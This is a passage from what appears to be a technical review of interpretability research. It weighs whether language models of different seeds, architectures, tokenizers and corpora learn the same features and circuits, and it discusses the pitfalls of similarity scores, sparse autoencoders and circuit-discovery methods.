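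Feucht and colleagues found two largely separate sets of attention heads. Token induction heads attend to the next token to copy, whereas concept induction heads attend to the last token of the next word. If the next word is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane". When they disabled the strongest token heads in Llama 2 7B, the model could no longer copy random tokens, and it paraphrased sentences that it had previously copied exactly. Disabling the strongest concept heads reduced the model's accuracy at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not at exact copying.

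A single-token name hides this distinction because its first token is also its last, so both kinds of head attend to the same place. Two models could use different kinds of head to copy "Mary" and still have the same attention pattern. Removing each kind of head separately would help show which one a model uses, although Feucht and colleagues found that this separated the two kinds less clearly for single-token words.

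Concept heads appeared in all four models. The Llama 3 and OLMo 2 tokenizers both come largely from cl100k, but the four models still cover three tokenizer lineages, so concept heads are unlikely to be a by-product of one vocabulary. Disabling token heads had similar effects in the Llama and OLMo models but less clear effects in Pythia. Pythia differs from the other models in its tokenizer, its corpus and the amount of training, with 0.3 trillion tokens compared with at least 2 trillion for each of the others, so this comparison cannot identify which difference is responsible.

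## How the measuring method can create agreement

Researchers compare the insides of two models by running the same text through both and applying the same tool to the results. The choice of text and tool can raise the measured agreement between models that learned different things, or hide agreement between models that learned the same thing.

### Similarity scores

The activation vectors of two models usually differ in length, and their entries don't correspond, so similarity scores compare relations among inputs instead. The researcher passes n inputs, such as sentences, through both models and records one vector per input from each.

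Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the dot products between the vectors of every pair of inputs. These form an n-by-n table for each model, which the researcher centres so that every row and column averages zero. If the centred tables are K and L,

CKA = Σ K(i,j) L(i,j) / √(Σ K(i,j)² × Σ L(i,j)²)

CKA is 1 when the two tables are the same up to scale. Because it uses all pairs of inputs, it mainly reflects their overall layout. Nearest-neighbour overlap is more local. For each input, it finds the share of the k closest inputs in one model that are also among the k closest in the other, then averages this share over all inputs.

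*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposed that networks approach a common statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even with different training data and objectives. Its best-known evidence compares vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, measuring the fraction of each item's 10 nearest neighbours that the two models share. This fraction rose with the language model's performance but reached only 0.16. The paper left open whether this reflects poor alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

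Part of the answer depends on what unrelated models would score. For nearest-neighbour overlap, chance is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 here, so 0.16 is roughly sixteen times chance. For CKA, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the chance level as

√(p × q) / (n − 1)

where p and q are the effective dimensions of the two models' activations, roughly the number of directions in which they vary substantially. If both are 200 and there are 1,024 inputs, unrelated models score about 0.2. Larger models often have wider layers, which can raise this chance level, so their CKA can go up without any more agreement. They also have more layers, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours models with more pairs to search.

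### The permutation baseline

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects by measuring the chance level directly:

1. Compute the score with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the order of one model's vectors, so that its vector for one input is paired with the other model's vector for a different input. Compute the score again, and repeat this with, for example, 200 shuffles.
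3. Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st as a threshold, τ. Unrelated models exceed it at most 5% of the time.
4. Rescale the original score s to max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

With a threshold of 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20. If the researcher reports the best pair of layers, they must apply each shuffle to all of a model's layers at once and then search again for the best pair.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but that little evidence shows the overall layout converging. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

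Shi and colleagues dispute the conclusion about overall layout. They found that the pair of layers with the highest chance level sets the threshold, even if another pair matches best. In three families of language models, this correction removed or reversed the trend of CKA with model size. In LLaMA-1, one of the three, the trend went from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend survived in the fourth family, Pythia, where it went from 0.93 to 0.89. When they compared models at a fixed layer instead of searching for the best one, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. Whether models converge in overall layout therefore remains unresolved.

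Other choices matter as much, including how the activations are prepared and how many inputs are tested. In the BLOOMZ family, both scores rose with model size when Shi and colleagues prepared the activations as the 2024 paper had, and both fell when they used a plainer normalisation. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the trend in nearest-neighbour overlap weakens as the test set grows from 1,024 pairs towards a million. When Shi and colleagues went from 256 images to 16,384 with k fixed at 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap expected by chance fell even faster, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in measured overlap to scale, since an input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it among 16,384 images than among 256.

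Most of this debate concerns vision models paired with language models. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared language models with one another and found nearly the reverse: strong agreement in overall layout and weaker agreement among neighbours. The results need not conflict, because two language models share far more than a language model and a vision model do, including much of their training text.

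The permutation baseline corrects for model size and chance, but not for shared training data. Shuffling breaks every relation between the two models' vectors for the same input, whatever the cause. If both models learned from the same corpus that two words have similar uses, the shuffled scores don't include this agreement, so the correction doesn't remove it.

The test inputs can also create agreement. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that similar inputs tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of any network, even one with random weights. Random networks can even score higher on similarity than trained ones, as in *Convergence Without Understanding*, and the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a similar case. Networks with random weights could easily pass a permutation test.

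Varying the amount of training is one way to tell learned agreement from this effect. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models each trained on just one of nine languages. CKA on matched sentences rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, while the shuffled scores stayed near zero. The test sentences stayed the same, so resemblance among them cannot explain the rise.

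### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations to find features. It has many internal units, called latents, and learns to reconstruct each activation vector from only a few of them. Researchers interpret a latent by looking at the text that activates it. An SAE also needs training text, which may differ from the text used to train the model.

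*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports how much the training text of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) matters for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot model. The researchers trained two SAEs on the same middle layer with identical settings, 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens each. They trained one on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. They tried to use each SAE to reconstruct the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. They needed more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to outperform a single latent from the chat SAE.

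General measures of quality barely reflected this gap. On chat text, the Pile SAE explained 75% of the variation in activations and the chat SAE explained 81%. The researchers suggest that harmful requests are too rare in the Pile for an SAE to devote one of its limited latents to them. They trained only one SAE on each dataset, so some of the difference could be due to the seed.

They also trained SAEs on Qwen's base model, the version before chat training. An SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. For this direction, the SAE's training text mattered more than which of the two models it was trained on.

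If researchers use the Pile to train SAEs for two models, both sets of latents will tend to represent what is common in the Pile, even if neither model was trained on it. This is a concern for any study that matches SAE features across models such as Pythia and Mamba.

SAEs can also make models look less alike than they are. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the SAE's random seed. The SAEs shared 30% of their features across seeds. If two different models share 25% of their features by a similar measure, their overlap is close to that of two SAEs trained on the same model.

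The missing 70% of features may matter less than it seems. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recur across seeds account for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features mostly respond to rare surface forms, but as a group they can still reflect the same few directions in activation space, which each SAE divides up differently.

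### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else. They also used Pythia's published weights from before training.

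They took 100 latents from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B explain each latent based on text that activated it. The same model then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in new text activated the latent. A latent scores well if its explanation makes these judgements accurate. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest Pythia model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest.

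A random network still preserves much of its input. A token always has the same input embedding, and the random layers transform it consistently, so an SAE can find a latent that responds to that token. When Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, the scores fell to near chance.

The latents did differ in how many different tokens they responded to. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random models, latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth.

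An untrained network is a useful control because it has learned nothing from a corpus but has the same design and tokenizer as the real model, and researchers can apply the same text and tool to it. Two untrained models with the same tokenizer could both have a latent for the token "the", so a match of that kind between trained models is no evidence that they learned the same feature. One of Heap and colleagues' versions of this control keeps the trained embeddings, which narrows the question to what the later layers learned.

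### Circuit discovery

Automated methods for finding circuits need pairs of prompts, one that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not. ACDC, a widely used method, treats the model as a graph of attention heads and feed-forward layers. It replaces the value each connection carries with the value from the corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the model's output hardly changes. ACDC keeps a connection only if it matters for the chosen prompts, so different prompts can give different circuits for the same model.

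In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, after which the model should produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands in the Pile, plus a mixture. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

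The overlap of two circuits is the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of only 0.37. Repeating the procedure with new words from the same band gave an overlap of only 0.39, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

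The circuits were also interchangeable in function. Connections that ACDC found for only one condition improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on that one. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that use different components, and the same procedure distinguished the two mechanisms.

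Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found differences between circuits that affect function, although the copying result might suggest that such differences are mostly noise. They wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing things like the number of people in an indirect object identification (IOI) prompt. They found circuits for these variants in GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested whether each circuit worked on other variants of its task. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

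One task lists objects in boxes and asks what a certain box contains. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

Overlap predicted these failures poorly. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one, and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither. Even 0.45 is higher than the 0.37 for the interchangeable copying circuits. The two studies used different models and discovery methods, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but no fixed level of overlap separates circuits that share a mechanism from those that don't.

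Mixing prompts from different tasks can hide differences in mechanism. Rai and colleagues combined arithmetic problems with the box questions and found a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. The circuits for the separate tasks were nearly useless on the other task's prompts. If two models each use different mechanisms for different parts of a dataset, a researcher could still find one faithful circuit in each and conclude that each has a single mechanism for the task.

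The method used to find circuits can also produce high overlap. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks in five models, using circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward layers. Circuits that one method found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, whereas circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23. With the first method, removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own. The circuits for different tasks contained largely the same feed-forward layers, so two models of the same design could have similar circuits simply because the method selects those layers for almost any task.

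The test of a circuit can also be too easy to pass. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including ones the discovery method rejected. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' largest model, this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points. Two circuits can then both appear to explain a behaviour when neither does without the extra connections.

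### Controls for a comparison between models

A comparison between models needs to be repeated on untrained versions of them, to measure how much agreement comes from the architecture, tokenizer, test text and measuring tool. The method also needs to be run twice on the same model, with a different sparse autoencoder seed or different prompts, to measure the most agreement it can detect.

Suppose 25% of the SAE features in one model have a match in another. If 10% match between untrained versions of the two models, and 30% match between two SAEs trained on the same model, then the trained models are three quarters of the way from the lower figure to the upper one. If 24% match between the untrained versions instead, training explains almost none of the agreement.

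A permutation baseline estimates how much agreement to expect by chance, but the researcher has to decide what to shuffle. If half the test inputs are code and half are prose, any two models that distinguish code from prose will beat a baseline that shuffles all the inputs together. Shuffling only within each half tests whether the models also agree on finer distinctions. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped inputs need restricted shuffles of this kind.

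Finally, the evaluation text should come from outside both training corpora, for example documents written after the developers collected those corpora. Otherwise two models may agree on a passage because both memorised it. New documents still contain mostly familiar words, and Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models and text-embedding models agree more on frequent words than on rare ones. Researchers should therefore report agreement separately for common and rare words, especially in studies restricted to single-token words. They should also choose the text used to train SAEs as carefully as the text used to compare them.

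## Experiments that change the seed or architecture but keep the corpus and tokenizer

Two models trained on the same corpus with the same tokenizer can still differ in their starting weights or in whether they have attention heads. If both learn the same mechanism, that mechanism does not depend on the difference between them, though it may still depend on the corpus or the tokenizer.

A mismatch is more informative than a match, because the shared corpus and tokenizer favour a match. For example, Fu and colleagues' LSTM failed to learn the separable number classes that a transformer learned from the same tokens, so sharing both does not guarantee agreement.

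### Neurons that recur across seeds

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared individual feed-forward neurons across five replications of GPT-2 that differ only in seed. They chose this setting as the one where the same neurons were most likely to recur, so that the result would give a rough upper limit for models that differ more.

They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens from the Pile. For each neuron in one model, they then found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly. The best of many thousands of correlations will be fairly high by luck, so they also computed the best correlation with random mixtures of the other model's neurons, and subtracted it:

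excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they admit has no principled basis. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.2%. Neurons that matched well in one seed usually matched well in the others.

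Two models can represent the same information with different combinations of neurons, which a comparison of single neurons would miss. These percentages therefore don't mean that the seed determines 95% or more of what a model learns. Features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find in Pythia-160M match across seeds much better than single neurons do, as described below.

The universal neurons are inactive on most text, fire strongly on a few inputs, and usually have a clear interpretation. Some respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. One fires when the previous token contains a comma, and another fires in medical text. One lowers the probability of every number token from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Some of these matches depend on the shared vocabulary. The year neuron could not exist in the same form in Qwen, which has no tokens for whole years,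 though the medical neuron could plausibly exist in a model with any tokenizer.

### When and where attention heads form

Most of the evidence on seeds comes from Pythia. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the original models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. The new runs also differ in the order of the training text. They were largely stable in benchmark performance, internal representations and weights.

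Trott used nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, to study heads that attend to the previous token. These heads supply the first step of an ordinary induction circuit. For a sentence of n tokens, Trott measured each head's average attention to the previous token:

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ A(i, i − 1)

Here A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the head directs from token i to the token before it, and the sum starts at the second token. Trott calculated R on sentences from ten short English stories at 16 points in training, and tracked the highest-scoring head in each model.

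In every model, strong previous-token attention appeared at around 1,000 updates, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all seeds and sizes. In larger models, this attention started to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The heads' positions varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and positions differed even more between sizes.

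The consistent timing could come from the contents of the Pile as a whole, or from training settings that all Pythia models share, such as the number of tokens per update. It can't come from the models all reaching some crucial passage at the same moment, because the order of the text differs between seeds. Trott also notes that the study measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions.

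In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) varied model size and training stage instead of the seed. They studied four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters: indirect object identification (IOI), greater-than, subject–verb agreement, and choosing a pronoun to match a name's usual gender. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

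The same kinds of attention head appeared at similar points in training across model sizes. Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in the IOI task, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster. On IOI, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned about as fast as the one with 160 million.

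In Pythia-160M, the heads that performed a given role changed during training, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Each checkpoint starts from the previous one's weights, so it is unsurprising that a circuit persists between them. The changes in heads are more interesting because they suggest that training favours the algorithm over any particular set of components. They do not show whether training on other text would favour the same algorithm.

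Tigges and colleagues also found that copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of words that have already appeared, help Pythia choose the correct name by reducing the score of the wrong one. Earlier work on GPT-2's IOI circuit had found that these heads reduce the score of the correct name. A study of Pythia alone would have missed this difference, but the two models differ in corpus, tokenizer and design, so the comparison can't show which of these is responsible.

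### Matching features between a transformer and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, made a larger change by comparing Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads. A Mamba block first applies a short convolution, which mixes each position with the three before it. It then updates a fixed-size summary of the text so far, called the state, from which later tokens get information about earlier ones. Both models were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer.

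Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of every layer in both models, 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba. Each SAE had 24,576 features. They ran a million tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned-up version of the RedPajama corpus, through both models and recorded when each feature was active. The matching score of Pythia feature i is

s(i) = maxⱼ corr(vᵢ, uⱼ)

where vᵢ lists the feature's activations on the million tokens, uⱼ does the same for Mamba feature j, and j runs over the features in all of Mamba's layers. A score of 1 means that some Mamba feature rises and falls exactly in step with the Pythia feature.

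The average score was 0.681. When Wang and colleagues replaced the Mamba SAEs with random ones of the same size and sparsity, the average was below 0.2. Two Pythia models with different seeds scored 0.725. Two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model scored 0.806, which is roughly the most the method can detect.

The preprint of the paper, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), gave higher averages of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.81 for the same three comparisons because it used OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. The published version includes several such variations:

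| Setting | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythia seeds | Two SAE seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlimPajama (main result) | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Another type of SAE | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

In every setting, Mamba matches Pythia nearly as well as another Pythia model does. Matched features also tend to lie at similar relative depths, so a feature in Pythia's layer 4 usually has its counterpart near layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Neurons matched much less well, averaging 0.291 when Wang and colleagues applied the same score to Pythia's neurons and the most similar units in Mamba.

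RWKV-4 shares the Pile and the tokenizer with both models but gave lower scores. Pythia's features scored 0.61 against RWKV's, and RWKV's scored 0.49 against Pythia's. The scores could be lower because the models really differ or because SAEs work less well on RWKV. Either way, a shared corpus and tokenizer do not guarantee high scores.

### What the subtraction isolates

To estimate how much the architecture matters, Wang and colleagues subtracted one score from another for each Pythia feature:

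d(i) = s(i, Mamba) − s(i, Pythia with another seed)

Like the reseeded Pythia model, Mamba differs from the original Pythia model in its starting weights, but it also has a different architecture. The subtraction should therefore cancel the effect of the seed and leave that of the architecture. It should also cancel the effect of a feature's complexity, since complex features get lower scores in both comparisons. For 90% of features, d was between −0.23 and 0.07. For more than 60%, it was within 0.05 of zero, and Wang and colleagues conclude that these features are consistently present in both architectures.

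The subtraction cancels whatever the two comparisons share, including the corpus and the tokenizer. A feature that exists only because of a formatting quirk in the Pile could score 0.9 against both Mamba and the other Pythia model, so d would be zero. A feature that any English text would produce could have the same scores. A d near zero therefore shows that changing the architecture made little difference to that feature's score for models trained on the Pile with this tokenizer.

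A d of zero doesn't show that a feature has a counterpart. A feature that scores 0.15 in both comparisons also has a d of zero, although it matches nothing in either model. Wang and colleagues found that features scoring below about 0.2 are mostly uninterpretable. To count as universal, the features in the 60% must therefore also meet a second condition, such as scoring above 0.7 in both comparisons.

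The two scores also come from searches of different sizes. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature has about 590,000 possible matches in Mamba but only about 295,000 in the other Pythia model. The best match tends to score higher when there are more candidates, which probably makes the effect of architecture look somewhat smaller than it is.

When the search runs in the opposite direction, from Mamba's features to Pythia's, the average score is 0.74, higher than the 0.72 between two Pythia models. Wang and colleagues explain that a larger share of Mamba's layers contains simple features, which match more easily. The average score therefore depends on the mix of features in the SAEs as well as on how similar the models are, so the higher score doesn't mean that Mamba is more similar to Pythia than a second Pythia model is.

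### The best matches are mostly single tokens

The simple features are also the ones that a shared tokenizer would most help to match. Wang and colleagues report that features with scores close to 1 typically respond to individual tokens, such as a particular word, prefix, suffix, letter, digit or punctuation mark. More than a quarter of Pythia's features scored above 0.95. Features with a more abstract theme mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8. For instance, a Pythia feature for kinds of intellectual work, or parts of them, best matched a Mamba feature for words related to books, videos and events, with a score of about 0.36.

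Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each feature's complexity from the passages that activated it most strongly, and simpler features had higher matching scores. The ratings are rough, explaining only 29% of the variation in human experts' ratings of 64 features. But matching scores also fell steadily from Pythia's early layers to its late ones, which is consistent with simpler features matching better if early layers contain simpler features.

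A feature that responds only to the token "in" detects what the tokenizer has already marked, so such features in two models will have almost perfectly correlated activations. Neither model has to learn much to produce one, since Heap and colleagues found single-token features even in random transformers. Wang and colleagues' random baseline doesn't account for this, because it randomises the SAE but keeps the trained language model.

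An invented example shows how much these features could affect the average. If 40% of features respond to single tokens and score 0.95, and the other 60% depend on context and score 0.5, the average is 0.68, almost exactly the published figure, even though most features match only moderately. The true proportions may be quite different, and an average of 0.68 is also compatible with much better matches among context-dependent features.

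The matching score also requires a shared tokenizer, because a correlation needs two lists of activations with one entry for each position. Comparing models only where both tokenizers end a token would not fully solve this, since a feature for a word fragment has no counterpart in a model whose tokenizer keeps the word whole.

A researcher could remove some of the tokenizer's contribution without training new language models by subtracting each feature's average activation on the current token before correlating two features. This would leave nothing to correlate for a feature that always responds equally to "in", but it would keep the context-dependent part of a feature that responds to "in" only before places. If most scores stayed high, they would be much stronger evidence for shared features than the published averages are.

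### An induction circuit without attention

Wang and colleagues' work on circuits is less exposed to this problem because an induction circuit has to relate several tokens to each other. They used path patching to look for one in Mamba. This method replaces an activation with its value from an altered input and lets the change affect the output only along chosen paths. They ran it on random sequences of the form A B … A, with 8 to 128 tokens between the two As, and measured the change in the model's score for B.

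They traced the circuit backwards in three steps:

1. They replaced the running state just before the second A with its value from a sequence in which another token stood in place of B. In layer 17, this lowered the score for B by 8 to 10 points. The effect in layer 20 was at most about 2 points, and most other layers had little effect.
2. They then replaced the inputs to layer 17's state one position at a time. Only the input at the position after B mattered. Replacing it lowered the score by 9 to 17 points, whereas replacing the input at B itself had almost no effect.
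3. Finally, they replaced what the convolution receives at each position. Both A and B turned out to matter, so the convolution combines information about the two tokens and writes it into the state at the next position.

When A appears again, the model retrieves the stored pair and predicts B. Wang and colleagues call this the same algorithm as the transformer's two-head circuit, because both models store what followed A in a form they can retrieve when A reappears.

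The difference is that the transformer stores the information at B, while Mamba stores it one position later, a pattern Wang and colleagues call the off-by-one motif. Mamba's design doesn't force this delay, since its convolution also has access to both tokens at B. They saw the same delay in the IOI task, where information about a name enters the state at the token after the name, and they do not know the reason.

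By Trott's criteria, the circuits have the same function and similar internal relations, but their implementation details differ. Wang and colleagues note that the comparison is qualitative and does not quantify how similar the circuits are. The comparison is still good evidence that induction does not need attention, but evidence that induction does not need the Pile has to come from models trained on other text, such as Fittschen and colleagues' German and Turkish models.

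### Three architectures trained on identical sequences

Released Pythia and Mamba models share a corpus, but their developers trained them separately. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, removed more of the differences by training their own Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4 models. The models had 130 to 169 million parameters, with six seeds for each architecture. For a given seed, all three models received the same OpenWebText sequences at the same updates and used Pythia's tokenizer. Training lasted 4,000 updates, or about 2 billion tokens.

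Michaelov and colleagues then compared the log-probabilities that the models assigned to words in about 78,000 sentences from FineWeb, none of which occurred in the training data. At every checkpoint from update 80 onwards, any two of the 18 models had a correlation of at least 0.93, whether they differed in seed, architecture or both.

At update 80, the models had read only about 42 million tokens. Under the rule that Aoyama and colleagues found, induction heads should form after roughly 2,000 updates with these settings, about twice as many as in Pythia. The models' predictions therefore agreed long before the transformers were likely to have an induction circuit.

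Simple statistics account for much of the agreement. Michaelov and colleagues predicted each model's log-probabilities from three quantities:

- the word's frequency in a corpus
- its probability given the four words before it, estimated from counts of five-word sequences (5-grams)
- its similarity in meaning to the preceding words, measured with a separate set of word vectors

Together, these explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model, at a peak early in training when predictions followed word frequency most closely. That share then fell as the models came to rely more on longer sequences, but after the earliest updates it never dropped below half, even in the largest Pythia models.

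A small calculation shows how far these statistics can explain the correlation between two models. Suppose they explain the same fraction R² of the variance in both, in the same way, and that the unexplained parts have a correlation of q. The total correlation is then

r = R² + (1 − R²)q

If R² is 0.95, the simple statistics alone produce a correlation of 0.95, even if the models have nothing else in common. If R² is 0.8, a correlation of 0.93 requires q to be 0.65, so the models must also agree in ways that the three quantities don't capture. Later in training, the situation is probably closer to the second case. The extra agreement could come from grammar, facts, copying or longer word sequences, and we can't tell which by comparing outputs.

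Agreement in behaviour also doesn't show that the models compute their predictions the same way. A table of word frequencies would correlate strongly with all 18 models at the early peak, although it has no circuits. Mamba and Pythia both copy a repeated sequence, but they store the information needed to do so at different positions. The 18 models would suit a study of mechanisms because researchers could compare circuits in three architectures after the same number of updates on the same text. Michaelov and colleagues have released all the checkpoints.

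Michaelov and colleagues also examined models trained on a second corpus, the Pile. They compared these Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with their own models and with GPT-2 replications trained on OpenWebText. All of the models went through the same phases in the same order, with word frequency dominating first and longer sequences becoming more important later. The OpenWebText models generally reached each phase in fewer updates than Pythia, even though each update contained only a quarter as many tokens. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction may be the main cause of the phases.

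The second corpus is only partly new. *What's In My Big Data?* found that half of OpenWebText's distinct documents also occur in the Pile, counting only exact copies. The overlap is much smaller as a share of the Pile. OpenWebText has about 8.7 billion tokens, according to *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025). If the shared documents are of average length, they contain about 4.4 billion tokens, or 1.5% of the 300 billion that Pythia models were trained on.

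Most of Pythia's training text is therefore not in OpenWebText, so the shared documents alone are unlikely to explain why the phases occur in the same order. When Michaelov and colleagues took word and sequence counts from the corpus that a model had not trained on, the three quantities predicted its behaviour almost as well. English word frequencies are similar enough in the two corpora that either can be used. This supports a claim about models of English text, but it also means that switching between these corpora hardly tests whether the phases depend on word frequencies.

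## Experiments that change the corpus

OpenWebText and the Pile are both mostly English, so models trained on them learn from largely the same words. A Chinese corpus is a much bigger change. In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in one model trained on English and another trained on Chinese.

### The IOI circuit in English and Chinese

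The English model was GPT-2 small, in which researchers first described the circuit. The Chinese model, CPM-distilled, has the same architecture and number of parameters. Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT translate fifteen sentence templates and the names into Chinese, and native speakers checked the results. The team then used path patching, working backwards from the output, to find the attention heads that affect the answer.

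Both models solve the task in three steps. If a prompt mentions Anna once and Tom twice, these are:

1. Detect the repeated name. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "Tom" to the first. Previous-token heads and induction heads also help to detect the repetition.
2. Suppress the repeated name. Inhibition heads stop later heads from attending to either "Tom".
3. Copy the other name. Name-mover heads attend to "Anna" and raise its score as the next word.

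When Zhang and colleagues removed an inhibition head from CPM, the name movers began to promote both names, so copying the right name depends on suppressing the wrong one.

The circuits also differ. GPT-2 has negative name movers, which lower the scores of names, including the right answer. Zhang and colleagues found none in CPM, but they did find a copy-suppression head in its last layer. This head gets its information directly from the duplicate-token heads and lowers the score of the repeated name.

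This difference probably has little to do with Chinese, because Pythia, an English model, also has copy-suppression heads that lower the wrong name's score.

GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.5% of prompts, and CPM did so on 84.5%. Guessing would give 50%. The right name was the most probable next token on 97.5% of prompts for GPT-2 but only 57.5% for CPM. CPM's circuit is therefore less reliable, and other components may have more influence on its answers.

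The similarity between the circuits is still good evidence that the three steps don't depend on English or on a particular corpus. The two models almost certainly share very little training text, and their tokenizers must differ. But the study compares only two models with the same architecture, and several of its features make a match easier to find.

Zhang and colleagues followed the procedure that had uncovered GPT-2's circuit and tested for known kinds of head, so an unfamiliar mechanism would have been harder to spot, although they did notice the copy-suppression head. They give no figure for how similar the two models' circuits are.

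The task was chosen because it is almost identical in English and Chinese, and the Chinese prompts are translations of the English ones. In each of Rai and colleagues' three models, for some pairs of IOI variants, neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant. The match may therefore not extend to Chinese sentences with a different structure. Every name was also a single token, so neither model had to reassemble a name from pieces.

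CPM-distilled is a smaller model distilled from another Chinese model, CPM-Generate. A Chinese teacher is no obvious source of English mechanisms, but Zhang and colleagues don't describe CPM-distilled's training or starting weights. If its developer had started from GPT-2's weights, the match would be inherited. This seems unlikely, because path patching gave quite different maps of where the two models process the names. By contrast, Fittschen and colleagues' models kept their induction heads in nearly the same places when they started from the same trained weights.

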